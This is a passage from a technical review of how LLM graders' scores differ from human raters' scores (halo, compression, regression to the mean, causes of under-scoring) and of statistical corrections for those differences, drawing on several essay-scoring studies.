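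Those were the lowest and highest correlations that Sunkavalli found when 12 models marked Portuguese essays on five criteria. Strong writers tend to do well on several criteria at once, so correlated scores alone don't show a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used the Rasch model to calculate each essay's expected score, subtracted it from the actual score, and correlated the differences.

Whether models show more halo than people is unresolved. The average for the models was 0.26. Trained people who had marked two sets of English stories had correlations of about 0 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, which suggested that models were at least as prone to halo. But the languages, essays and criteria were different. When 11 models scored the same English stories on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

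| Stories | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience stories | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Long stories | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose sharply when Sunkavalli analysed people and models together, although the human scores and everything else stayed the same. A likely reason is that each story's estimated quality then came mostly from the models' scores. If a person liked a story more than the models did, their scores would be higher than expected on every trait, and the calculation would count this as halo. The comparison on the same stories may therefore be unfair to people. Sunkavalli also ran it only after seeing the original result, and considers the question open.

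The evidence on reducing halo is clearer. Sunkavalli had six cheaper models rescore 125 Portuguese essays with a separate call for each criterion, which took five calls per essay instead of one. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

Separate calls can also change the offsets. In the graduate writing study, GPT-4o's averages for the nine criteria ranged from 5.4 to 7.4 when it scored them all in one answer, and from 6.0 to 6.9 when each had its own call. The range also shrank by nearly half for Gemini and by half for Llama. All three models scored connectors 0.5 to 0.9 points higher in separate calls, so some of the unevenness between criteria came from scoring them together. This cannot explain all of it, since the LLMs in Rao and Callison-Burch's study scored each trait in its own call and still scored grammar much more harshly than cohesion.

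### Compression

When a model compresses the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low, its average offset depends on which texts it receives. If its scores match people's at some point *m* and rise by only *b* points for each point on the human scale, the offset on a set of texts with a human mean of *H* is

offset = (1 − *b*)(*m* − *H*)

With *m* = 4 and *b* = 0.5, the model scores 0.75 points too low on texts with a human mean of 5.5, and 0.5 too high on texts with a human mean of 3. Researchers could therefore correctly describe the same model as harsh or lenient, depending on the quality of the texts they tested.

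Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found strong compression in three recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models gave marks out of 100 to psychology assignments from three British universities. Corsi and colleagues chose the prompts using some of the assignments and tested them on the other 608. The table shows the average difference between the machine and human marks.

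| Human mark | Average difference (model minus human) |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The standard deviation of each model's marks was between 46% and 83% of that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Corsi and colleagues cite a similar result from Wetzler and colleagues (2025), who found that machine marks for undergraduate psychology essays were higher than instructors' marks for weak work and lower for strong work.

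The average offset across the three models was nearly the same at all three universities (−2.6 at Cambridge, −2.7 at Manchester Metropolitan and −2.5 at Nottingham). The formula above predicts a more negative offset at Cambridge, where the average human mark was about five points higher than at the other two. The prompts described how marks were usually distributed at each university, which may have shifted the point towards which the models compressed their marks.

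Human raters can also compress the scale. Crowd workers compressed their ratings of the SummEval summaries relative to the experts, so a model that matched the experts would seem to exaggerate differences when compared with the crowd. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini rate the strength of bias in chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and report from a study with 47 participants that its ratings correlated well with human judgment. A good correlation would be equally possible if the people, the model or neither had compressed the scale.

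### How regression to the mean imitates compression

Even a model that scores every text perfectly can appear to compress. Human scores contain random error, so the texts that people score 6 include some that deserve a 5 and were lucky. The expected true quality of a text is

mean + reliability × (human score − mean)

Suppose the mean score is 4 and a single human rater's scores have a reliability of 0.6. Because of regression to the mean, texts that the rater scored 6 have an expected true quality of 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. A perfect model would give them 5.2 on average and look 0.8 points too low. On texts that the rater scored 2, it would average 2.8 and look 0.8 points too high. Averaging the scores of three such raters raises the reliability to 0.82 and cuts the apparent error to 0.36 points.

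On a scatter plot, the perfect model's fitted line has a slope equal to the reliability of the human scores. A slope below 1 is therefore weak evidence of compression unless it is clearly below that reliability.

Corsi and colleagues had only one human mark per assignment, so they could not measure how reliable the marks were. They cite earlier research in which pairs of markers on compulsory psychology courses had correlations from 0.47 to 0.93. Even if the reliability of their own marks were only 0.47, a perfect marker's slope would be 0.47, well above the slopes of their three models, which were between 0.25 and 0.30. Regression to the mean therefore probably explains only part of the pattern, unless the marks were much less reliable than that.

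Sunkavalli found a similar pattern in the Portuguese essays. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the models marked the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points lower. Since these essays also had only one set of human marks, Sunkavalli checked for compression in the English essays, which had two.

The check sorts essays by one rater's score and then measures the difference between the model's score and the other rater's. In the example above, essays that the first rater scores 6 have an expected true quality of 5.2. The second rater's errors are independent of the first's, so the second rater and a perfect model would both give these essays 5.2 on average. Their average difference would be zero, so any trend that remains must come from the model. The table shows how the typical model's offset changed from weaker to stronger essays.

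| Essays | Median change in offset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer essays | −0.72 on a range of 5 | Compression in all 11 models |
| Patience stories | −3.28 on a range of 12 | Compression in all 11 models |
| Other argumentative essays | – | No compression |
| Long stories | +2.04 on a range of 25 | The reverse |

On the long stories, the models were harsher on weak work than on strong work. The same 11 models marked all four sets, so compression occurs on some tasks but is not a general property of these models.

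On Rao and Callison-Burch's learner essays, the models scored lower overall and also compressed the scale. Across all six traits, the slopes for Jev and the LLMs were between 0.29 and 0.44. The slope between one human rater and the other was 0.50, which implies a reliability of about 0.67 for their mean. A perfect model would therefore have had a slope of about 0.67. Despite the compression, the models did not overrate weak essays. Gemini's average offset was −0.59 levels on the essays with the lowest overall scores and −1.09 on those with the highest. Rounding of the human scores accounts for roughly 0.2 levels of such offsets.

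The models in that study hardly used the top two levels of the scale but used the bottom one far more than people did, so they were not simply avoiding both ends. Out of 1,548 trait scores, the rounded human reference was 1 only once, while Gemini gave 30 scores of 1 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 376. The bottom of the scale may have limited how harshly the models could score weak essays, which would also make the gap grow with quality.

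Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by grouping texts by something other than their human scores. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs do not grade essays like humans*, found that models scored short essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor errors lower. The human raters' random error doesn't affect an essay's length, so regression to the mean cannot produce this difference. If people generally give longer essays higher marks, the result will look like compression on a scatter plot. But the models may be using the full scale and giving less credit for length, or taking off more for small mistakes.

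## Why do some models score lower than trained raters?

Researchers have suggested several reasons for under-scoring, but few experiments isolate any one of them. An explanation has to account for the models' lower average scores as well as their disagreement with human raters about particular texts.

### Conventions missing from the rubric

Trained raters know things their rubric leaves out. The students in the Huang study, for example, learned the scale through training and a test, while ChatGPT had only two scored examples. A model given only a written rubric has even less guidance.

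Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that such conventions explain the low scores in their study. Their rubric for the learner essays labels the highest level of grammar "native-like", and the three LLMs' scores fell furthest below the human raters' on grammar. A model may read this label as allowing only the smallest mistakes, while raters who are used to learners' writing may accept a few slips.

The researchers call this account exploratory. They looked for possible conventions in the models' errors after seeing the low scores, so the same scores can't also confirm the account. They compared their rubrics with the raters' original instructions only for the learner essays. For the other six sets of texts, the raters' written instructions may contain a convention that the models never saw. If so, the gap there would come from the researchers' choice of rubric, not from unwritten knowledge.

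The main difficulty for this explanation is Perplexity's classifier, the Decider. It received the same rubric without examples, yet one version exactly matched the human reference score on 51.0% of the learner-essay ratings, close to the 51.4% rate at which one human rater matched the other. If the rubric left out something essential, the Decider should have done badly too. It may have learned the conventions from the human ratings in its training data, but Rao and Callison-Burch do not explain its success on the essays.

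Models may also give lower scores because they read rubrics too literally. Jev's developer warns that Jev can do this with negations and with words that limit the scope of a criterion. The LLMs were instructed to watch for both, but they still gave lower scores than people did.

Corsi and colleagues had three models mark psychology assignments using 27 versions of a prompt. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, the information they gave about how marks were usually distributed, and the steps the model had to follow. The university's full rubric made no model more accurate, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks out of 100. This may be because human markers rely on knowledge that isn't in the rubric, or because the models used the rubric badly.

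A more direct test came from prompts that told the models how often human markers had awarded each grade. These prompts reduced the average error of Claude and Gemini by about half a mark. GPT-5.4 was already marking too low, and with this information its marks fell by a further 0.9. Examples might help more, because grade frequencies don't show what a first-class assignment looks like. Corsi and colleagues cite Yancey and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 came close to human levels of agreement on short second-language essays only when the prompt contained calibration examples.

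Rao and Callison-Burch propose scoring the learner essays again with a sample essay for each level in the prompt. If the offset shrinks, missing conventions probably caused part of it. They also suggest replacing the "native-like" label on the grammar scale with a list of observable features, and giving the models' rubrics to untrained human readers. If those readers also scored low, the cause would be a lack of training, not something peculiar to language models.

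The sample essays would need careful handling, because a scored example can shift a model's scores without teaching it anything about quality. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading prompt for a financial assistant in which adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In the paper's experiments, a reference answer with a stated score from 1 to 4 moved several models' scores towards that number. Including one example for every score level should roughly cancel these effects.

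### Reluctance to give top scores

A model might reserve the top levels for exceptional work, regardless of how those levels are described. Rao and Callison-Burch list this as a possible cause. On the learner essays, the LLMs and Jev hardly ever used levels 4 and 5, which made up 36.3% of the human scores.

A model that gives almost no 4s or 5s isn't necessarily avoiding high scores in particular. A rater who took one level off every score would also give almost none, because only essays that deserved a 5 would get a 4.

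Avoiding the top levels also lowers scores too little to explain the harshest models. Suppose a model matched the human scores, except that it gave a 3 wherever people gave a 4 or a 5. Even if all of those human scores were 5s, the model's average would be only 0.363 × 2 = 0.73 levels lower. GPT-5.6 Luna's average was about 1.27 levels below the same rounded human scores. It also gave far more 1s than people did, which avoiding the top levels would not explain.

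If Jev often gave a 3 only slightly more probability than a 4 and so scored a 3, averaging over its probabilities should raise its scores noticeably. On the learner essays, averaging gave scores only 0.09 levels higher than picking the most likely level. On single chatbot turns, the difference was 0.21 levels, which removed most of the offset, so these near-ties may matter for some material.

Llama 2's marks for the ASAP computer essays look more like a real ceiling, since it never gave more than 4 out of 6. Kundu and Barbosa grouped the essays by average human mark, and Llama averaged 3.95 on the 806 essays with a human average above 4. Lowering each of those human averages to 4 would reduce the overall human average by at least 0.3 points, nearly half of the 0.64-point gap between Llama and the human raters. ChatGPT marked essays harshly at almost every level, averaging 2.01 on those 806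 essays and 1.82 on the ones with a human average between 2 and 4.

Other models often give top scores. In Li, Dou and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 gave the maximum of 5 to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give 4. GPT-4o-mini gave full marks to most of the workplace responses at Gap. Language models therefore don't seem to avoid top scores in general, though particular models may give certain scores more often.

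Adding a new level above the current top one would test whether a model avoids the highest position on a scale. If it does, it should give the old top level more often once that level is no longer the highest, whereas a model that goes by the descriptions should not. Li, Dou and colleagues came close to this test when they replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals and listed the levels in a different order. The overall distribution of scores stayed much the same, except with the small model Qwen3-8B. The test would be more informative on models that rarely give high scores, such as those that marked the learner essays.

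### Penalties for mistakes and informal style

Models may take off more points for poor grammar or a casual tone than trained raters do. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 answers each for maths, programming and essay questions. They then made three altered versions of each answer, meant to keep the content the same: one with grammar and spelling mistakes, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models, told to judge only the content and ignore grammar, style and informality, scored every version from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the altered essays lost compared with the originals.

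| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language had a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so it affected nearly every essay. In maths and programming, only one of the twelve differences was significant.

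This is good evidence that a model can mark an essay down for its style even when the prompt forbids it. A casual rewrite may also lose some precision, but that seems unlikely to explain a drop of almost two points.

Jadhav and colleagues' study is weaker evidence that models penalize style more than people do. Their plot shows that Qwen's scores for the informal and non-native essays were below the human scores. But they used one human score per question, based on content, for every version of the answer. Human raters might have marked the informal essays down too. If they had taken off 1.5 points where Llama took off 1.9, style would account for only 0.4 points of any gap between Llama and human raters.

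Kundu and Barbosa looked for signs of such penalties by correlating the marks for ASAP essays with features of the texts, including length and the number of misspellings.

| Rater | Computer essays, length | Computer essays, misspellings | Patience stories, length | Patience stories, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human rater | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
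| ChatGPT | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.24 |

Human marks rose strongly with length and slightly with the number of misspellings, while ChatGPT's fell slightly as misspellings increased. Kundu and Barbosa conclude that human graders often overlook parts of the rubric, while both LLMs seem to take mistakes into account.

However, longer essays have room for more mistakes, and people give longer essays higher marks. A partial correlation removes the effect of length:

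partial *r* = (*r*ₛₘ − *r*ₛₗ*r*ₘₗ) / √[(1 − *r*ₛₗ²)(1 − *r*ₘₗ²)]

Here *s* is the score, *m* the number of misspellings and *l* the length. Suppose misspellings and length had a correlation of 0.4 on the computer essays. The partial correlation between misspellings and scores, controlling for length, would then be −0.25 for the human rater and −0.22 for ChatGPT. People would penalize misspellings about as much as ChatGPT, although the correlations that don't control for length have opposite signs.

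Spelling also explains very little of ChatGPT's low average. ChatGPT wrote a reason for each mark, and Kundu and Barbosa grouped the essays by whether the reason mentioned misspellings. ChatGPT's marks for the computer essays averaged 1.78 when it mentioned several misspellings and 1.91 when it mentioned none. The human average for all the essays was about 4.3, so ChatGPT marked far lower than the human raters even when it didn't mention spelling errors. On the patience stories, ChatGPT's two averages were 1.39 and 2.32, compared with a human average of 8.0.

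More recent models may be more sensitive to style than people. Mathew and colleagues' finding that models marked down longer essays with minor errors suggests this. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of the psychology assignments and found that a combined measure of sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks but not the human ones. Linguistic features and the university together accounted for 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks, but 11% of the variation in human marks. Random error in the human marks probably explains part of the difference.

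A model that favours a particular style, such as complex sentences, gives some essays higher marks and others lower ones. This preference brings its average below the human average only if most essays lack that style.

To measure how much style contributes to the gap between model and human scores, researchers would need to have both trained raters and models mark the original and altered essays, without knowing which versions belong together. Each stylistic feature's contribution is the model's extra penalty for it multiplied by the share of ordinary essays that have it. If a model took off one point more than trained raters for informal language, and 30% of ordinary essays were informal, this would lower its average by 0.3 points relative to theirs.

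### Prompts and scales

Researchers can change the level of a model's scores by asking for strict or lenient marking, as the study of computer-science exams showed. Under-scoring could also result accidentally from choices such as the number of points on the scale or the order in which the prompt lists them.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks on each of three grading scales. The table compares the average human score with the average model score.

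| Scale | Absolute-agreement ICC | Average absolute difference (% of range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best agreement overall, but for open-ended chatbot answers the ICC was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so these rankings of the scales are uncertain. People and models used the same scale each time, so a change in agreement could come from either group.

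Neither measure in the table shows whether the models scored too high or too low, but the absolute differences show that the models' combined offset was at most about 12% of the range on any of the three scales. This is smaller than most of the offsets on the ASAP essays, but the material was very different.

Li, Dou and colleagues kept a five-level scale and changed how the prompt presented it. On one benchmark, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Using letters instead of numbers changed 18% of GPT-4o's scores. The overall distributions hardly moved for most models, so many of these changes must have cancelled out, and they are unlikely to produce a large offset. Adding a reference answer with a stated score of 5 changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores and generally brought models' scores closer to the human ranking. Li, Dou and colleagues do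 not settle what causes these shifts.

Corsi and colleagues give more direct evidence about under-scoring because they report how prompts changed the average signed error. One instruction asked the models to avoid squeezing marks into a narrow middle range. It lowered Claude's marks by 0.32 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.22, although both were already too low, and it made no model more accurate. Asking a model to spread out its marks can lower the average if it moves them mostly downwards.

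Even with its most accurate prompt, each of the three models marked lower than people on average at all three universities, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks. The best prompt was different for each model, and the ranking of the prompts varied greatly between universities. The samples were small, with 27 assignments at Cambridge and 32 at Nottingham, so some of this variation was probably due to chance.

Under-scoring persisted when Rao and Callison-Burch changed their prompts, which is the main objection to blaming prompts. But they only tested variations on their own prompts. A better test would take the prompts from one study with harsh scores and one with generous scores, such as the ASAP and Estonian essay studies, and use both with the same models on both sets of essays.

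### Generous human raters

A negative offset can also mean that people score too high. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reviews how managers rate employees on five-level scales. In ten sets of company ratings, at most 9% of employees got one of the two lowest levels. Most ratings were at the middle level or just above it.

Rilke and Sliwka's main experiment uses a task with a known correct answer. In an earlier study by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024), crowd workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Other crowd workers saw the result for one page and estimated the percentage correct over all ten. Some of these raters learned that a higher rating would increase the worker's bonus. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information.

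When the bonus depended on the rating, people gave 9.7 points more out of 100 for the same performance. GPT-5-mini's ratings didn't change. For a worker who got 40% right on the visible page, Rilke and Sliwka's estimates imply these average ratings:

| Rater | No bonus at stake | Bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 41 |

A researcher who compared the model only with the second group of people would find that the model's scores were about 10 points lower. But the model's average error was 12.6 points smaller than people's when a bonus was at stake, and 8.9 points smaller when there was no bonus.

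This shows that human leniency can make a model appear to under-score, but not that it did so with essays. The raters in this experiment were crowd workers whose leniency earned someone money, while trained raters who mark strangers' essays have less reason to be lenient.

GPT-5-mini also gave lenient ratings when it had no objective measure of performance. Rilke and Sliwka asked it to rate the chief executives of the largest listed US companies in 2024. It put 39% of them above the middle of a five-level scale and only 0.4% below. When told to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, it gave that rating to 0.2%. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this leniency from human writing about performance. If models generally inherit human leniency, it is harder to explain why they would score essays lower than people do.

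Whether the human average is the right standard depends on what the score means. An essay has no true score, unlike the typing task, which had a true percentage that both people and the model could miss. If a 4 means the mark that trained raters in a particular exam would give, their average is the standard by definition, and a model that scores lower is wrong however closely it follows the rubric. But the raters can also be wrong if a 4 means that the essay fits the written description of a 4.

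Trained raters may agree closely because they learned the same generous standard, so their agreement doesn't show that the models are too strict. The later annotator who marked the ASAP computer essays more strictly shows that readers can apply different standards. A new panel of experienced raters could test whether the original raters were generous by scoring the essays without the original training and justifying each score from the rubric. If the panel's average were close to the models', the original raters were probably generous by the rubric's standard, but if it were close to the original human average, the better explanation would be that the models are too strict.

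### Which explanations have experimental support?

Experiments show that prompts and writing style can change a model's scores, but not how much either contributes to the gap with trained raters. The effects of prompts varied between models, and the style experiment had no human scores for the altered essays. There is also experimental evidence that people score leniently when money is at stake, but it is conjecture that leniency plays a role in essay marking.

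Models may score lower because they lack the scoring conventions that trained raters use, or because they tend to avoid top scores. Both explanations are still conjectures. The first seems more promising because missing conventions could vary by trait or dataset, as the offsets do, whereas a general tendency to avoid top scores should appear wherever people give many of them.

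## When does the gap matter, and can it be corrected?

A constant offset is harmless when the scores are used only to rank texts scored by the same model. It matters when someone compares a score with a fixed value, such as a pass mark, or with a score from another source, such as a human rater or a different model. A fairly small set of human scores is enough to remove most of an offset. But the usual corrections don't improve how well the model ranks texts, so individual scores can still be far from the human ones.

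### Uses that an offset distorts

If a model consistently rates the informativeness of a chatbot's answers half a point too low, the average that a developer reports will also be half a point too low.

Differences between averages are safer. If the model scores both chatbots' answers 0.6 points too low, the error cancels. But if it takes 0.3 points off one chatbot's answers and 0.6 off the other's, two equally good chatbots will appear 0.3 points apart. Compression also distorts differences. Model C in the running example uses half the human range, so it would shrink a two-point difference to one point.

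Even rankings go wrong if different models score different texts. The 219-point gap in severity between models on the Portuguese essays could easily determine which of two students ranks higher.

When essays are graded against a pass mark, a model that marks lower than people do can fail some essays that people would pass. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 on the 0–1,000 scale of the Portuguese essays and checked the decisions of Nova Lite, which marked 148 points lower than people on average. Of all the essays in the sample, 56% passed by the human marks but failed by Nova Lite's. The evidence from the English computer essays is firmer because their human marks are more dependable. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and the second human rater's marks as the standard, the first human rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays. The 11 models wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of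 66%.

An offset could also mislead researchers choosing a model, because it lowers weighted kappa and they often pick the model with the highest kappa. Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset on half of the Portuguese essays, subtracted it from the marks on the other half, and ranked the models by kappa with and without the correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of models changed order, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test therefore shows no demonstrable effect on the ranking, but it could have missed a small one.

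### Correcting single scores

Corrections start from a set of texts, called anchors, that both people and the model have scored.

The simplest correction is to subtract the offset from each new score. If the model's mean on the anchors is 4 and the human mean is 5, the offset is −1, so each new score goes up by 1.

Linear equating matches the spread of the scores as well as their mean:

corrected score = x̄ + (*s*ₓ / *s*ᵧ)(*y* − ȳ)

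Model C's scores and the human scores both average 5, but the human scores are spread twice as widely, so a model score of 4 becomes 5 + 2 × (4 − 5) = 3.

Equipercentile mapping matches the whole distribution of model scores to the distribution of human scores. For each model score, the researcher finds the share of anchors that the model scored at or below that level, then finds the human score with the same share at or below it. If 20% of the anchors got 3 or less from the model and 20% got 4 or less from people, a model score of 3 becomes a 4. Unlike the other two corrections, this mapping can follow a curve.

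The table shows the mean absolute error of the four example models after each correction, ignoring the limits of the scale.

| Model | Uncorrected | Offset removed | Linear equating | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0 |

Adding 1 corrects Model A's scores, and stretching corrects Model C's. Model D needs a curved correction, because it scores every explanation except the best one too low. Adding its average shortfall of 1.6 would raise the best explanation's score to 8.6 on a scale that ends at 7. Nothing corrects Model B's scores, because their only error is that they rank the explanations in the wrong order.

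The table overstates how well equipercentile mapping works because each correction is fitted and tested on the same five explanations. The method corrects the scores of any model that ranks those five perfectly, so a fair test needs new texts.

### Why error remains

Sunkavalli fitted the corrections on 100 anchor essays in Portuguese and tested them on 400 others, over 200 random splits. The table shows the root mean square error, averaged over the 12 models, and the wrong decisions at the 600-point mark for Nova Lite.

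| Correction | Error (points) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset removed | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Removing the offset prevented most of the wrongful fails, but the model still put 26% of all essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

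The error that remains comes mostly from disagreement about which essays are better. Once the means and spreads match, only the scatter term from the earlier breakdown remains:

mean squared difference = 2(1 − *r*)*s*ₓ²

The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' correlations with them averaged 0.515. The expected error is therefore 180 × √(2 × 0.485), or about 177 points. Part of that error is random error in the human marks, which no correction of the model can remove.

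This also explains why equipercentile mapping did badly. Its error of 178 points is almost exactly what a perfect match of the two distributions would give at this correlation, so overfitting to the 100 anchors, which is Sunkavalli's explanation, probably played little part.

If the linear correction had matched the spreads, its error should also have been about 177 by the same arithmetic. Its actual error was 154, which is what a regression line would give (180 × √(1 − 0.515²)), so the method was probably closer to regression than to equating as defined above. Regression multiplies the stretching factor by *r*, which pulls every corrected mark towards the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, an extreme mark from the model is only weak evidence that an essay is exceptional, so an estimate nearer the mean is closer to the human mark on average. However, the corrected marks spread only about half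 as widely as the human ones.

The best correction therefore depends on the purpose. Regression gives the best estimate of a single essay's score, while matching the distributions is better for estimating how many essays deserve a pass or a distinction. Equipercentile mapping, which matches the distributions, got the overall pass rate right even though 28% of its decisions were wrong, because it wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed.

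Equipercentile mapping did better in a comparison of 17 correction methods. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a version that updates with each new human score, using four models and five datasets with 1–5 scales. It ranked first overall and reduced the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 levels. The ranking was based partly on how well each method reproduced the distribution of human scores, which equipercentile mapping is designed to do. A method that used scored examples had a slightly lower error, 0.52, but reproduced the distribution less well. The median Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction.

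### How many human scores does a correction need?

Correcting an offset takes few anchor essays. In Sunkavalli's test, removing it with 10 anchors reduced the error from 191 to 167 points, while using 30 reduced it to 162 and using 100 reduced it to 160. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after a fixed 100 or 200 human scores was more reliable than using rules to detect when a correction had stopped improving.

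Flexible corrections need more anchors (items with reference scores) than linear ones. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model scored 0.71 points too high on average, and a linear correction and a neural network each removed nearly all of that offset with 100 anchors. With that many anchors, the linear correction reproduced the distribution of reference scores about twice as well as the neural network. With 1,500 anchors, the neural network was better on every measure because the relationship between the model's scores and the reference scores was curved. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so the study compares the two methods but doesn't show how well the corrected scores would match human ratings.

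A researcher can choose the anchors once and reuse them for every new model. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová et al., 2026) selected 32 recorded conversations between strangers as anchors, each with a success score based on the speakers' own survey answers. Matching the mean and standard deviation of the model's scores to those of the human scores on these anchors reduced the average distance between the two distributions from 0.69 to 0.48. Matching the lowest and highest scores instead increased the distance to 0.81, because those scores depend on one or two conversations.

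They then applied the corrections to a new kind of material, phone calls in which people booked or changed a flight. The average distance between the models' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Even so, a rule that always chose the shorter call did at least as well as most of the models at picking the call that handled the task better. Putting models on one scale therefore makes their scores comparable but doesn't necessarily make them accurate.

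Corrections also fail if the items have too little in common. Subasic and colleagues found that no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks where each item has its own marking criteria. They recommend a separate correction for each dimension. In the learner essays, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's grammar scores needed to be raised by 1.71 levels, but the same correction would have made its cohesion scores almost a level and a half too high.

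A correction can't move scores past the ends of the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts. The study used 330 expert scores to fit an isotonic regression, a step-shaped curve that never falls as the model's score rises. This removed the average gap between model and expert scores, but it raised all the scores on a scale that stopped at 5, so the scores of good diagnoses ended up closer together.

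### Model updates

A correction applies to only one version of a model. Sunkavalli simulated a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 one year to Sonnet 4.6 the next by comparing their marks for the same essays. Sonnet 4.6's marks were 133 points lower, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human marks, so a school that switched would have seen an apparent decline even if its students' writing had not changed. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchors reduced the apparent change to −0.1 points on average. A school would draw only one set of anchors, and its error would be within 13 points in 95% of cases.

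All five version changes in the study shifted the marks by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

In four of the five cases, the update changed weighted kappa as well as severity. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement with people, so that ordinary checks would miss them. A fall in kappa can serve as a warning, but it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

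Rescoring the same texts with both versions is more direct. A paired *t*-test on 20 essays, which compares each essay's two marks, had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. This check requires no human marks because it compares the model only with its earlier version, but correcting a shift relative to people does.

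A model can change without users knowing, because some of a provider's model names point to whichever version is current. Sunkavalli therefore had every model mark the same 12 essays at temperature zero at the start, middle and end of data collection, and discovered through these checks that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable.

### Correcting an average

Researchers who only need an average don't have to correct every score. Prediction-powered inference combines many model scores with a few human ones:

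corrected mean = model's mean on all texts − average of (model − human) on the texts with human scores

Suppose a model gives 1,000 explanations an average of 4.2 for informativeness. On 50 others from the same source, the model averages 4.1 and people average 4.7. The model's offset is −0.6, so the corrected mean is 4.8. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong judgments, this correction gives an unbiased estimate at any sample size if both samples come from the same population.

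The uncertainty has two parts, one from each sample:

standard error = √(*s*ᵧ² / *N* + *s*ᵈ² / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of texts with only model scores, *n* is the number with human scores, and *s*ᵈ is the standard deviation of the differences between human and model scores. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.12 and the 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 5.0. The 50 human scores alone would give about 4.4 to 5.0. The 1,000 model scores alone would give a precise but wrong interval of 4.1 to 4.3.

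Adding 0.6 to all 1,000 scores and treating them as human scores would give the right mean but far too narrow an interval. Arawjo (2026) warns against this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* because it ignores the uncertainty in the offset.

A refined version of the method gives the model scores less weight if they correlate poorly with the human ones. The benefit is equivalent to having more human scores:

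effective number = *n* / [1 − *r*²(1 − *n* / *N*)]

In this formula *N* includes the texts with human scores. With 30 human scores, 300 model scores and an *r*² of 0.4, the result is 47, a gain of 17. Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a model below 0.2. In the Huang study, all of ChatGPT's Pearson correlations reach 0.4 when squared, though the lowest, 0.636, only just does. Sunkavalli's models fell short of 0.4 on the Portuguese essays, where the highest *r*² was 0.31.

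### Correcting a pass rate

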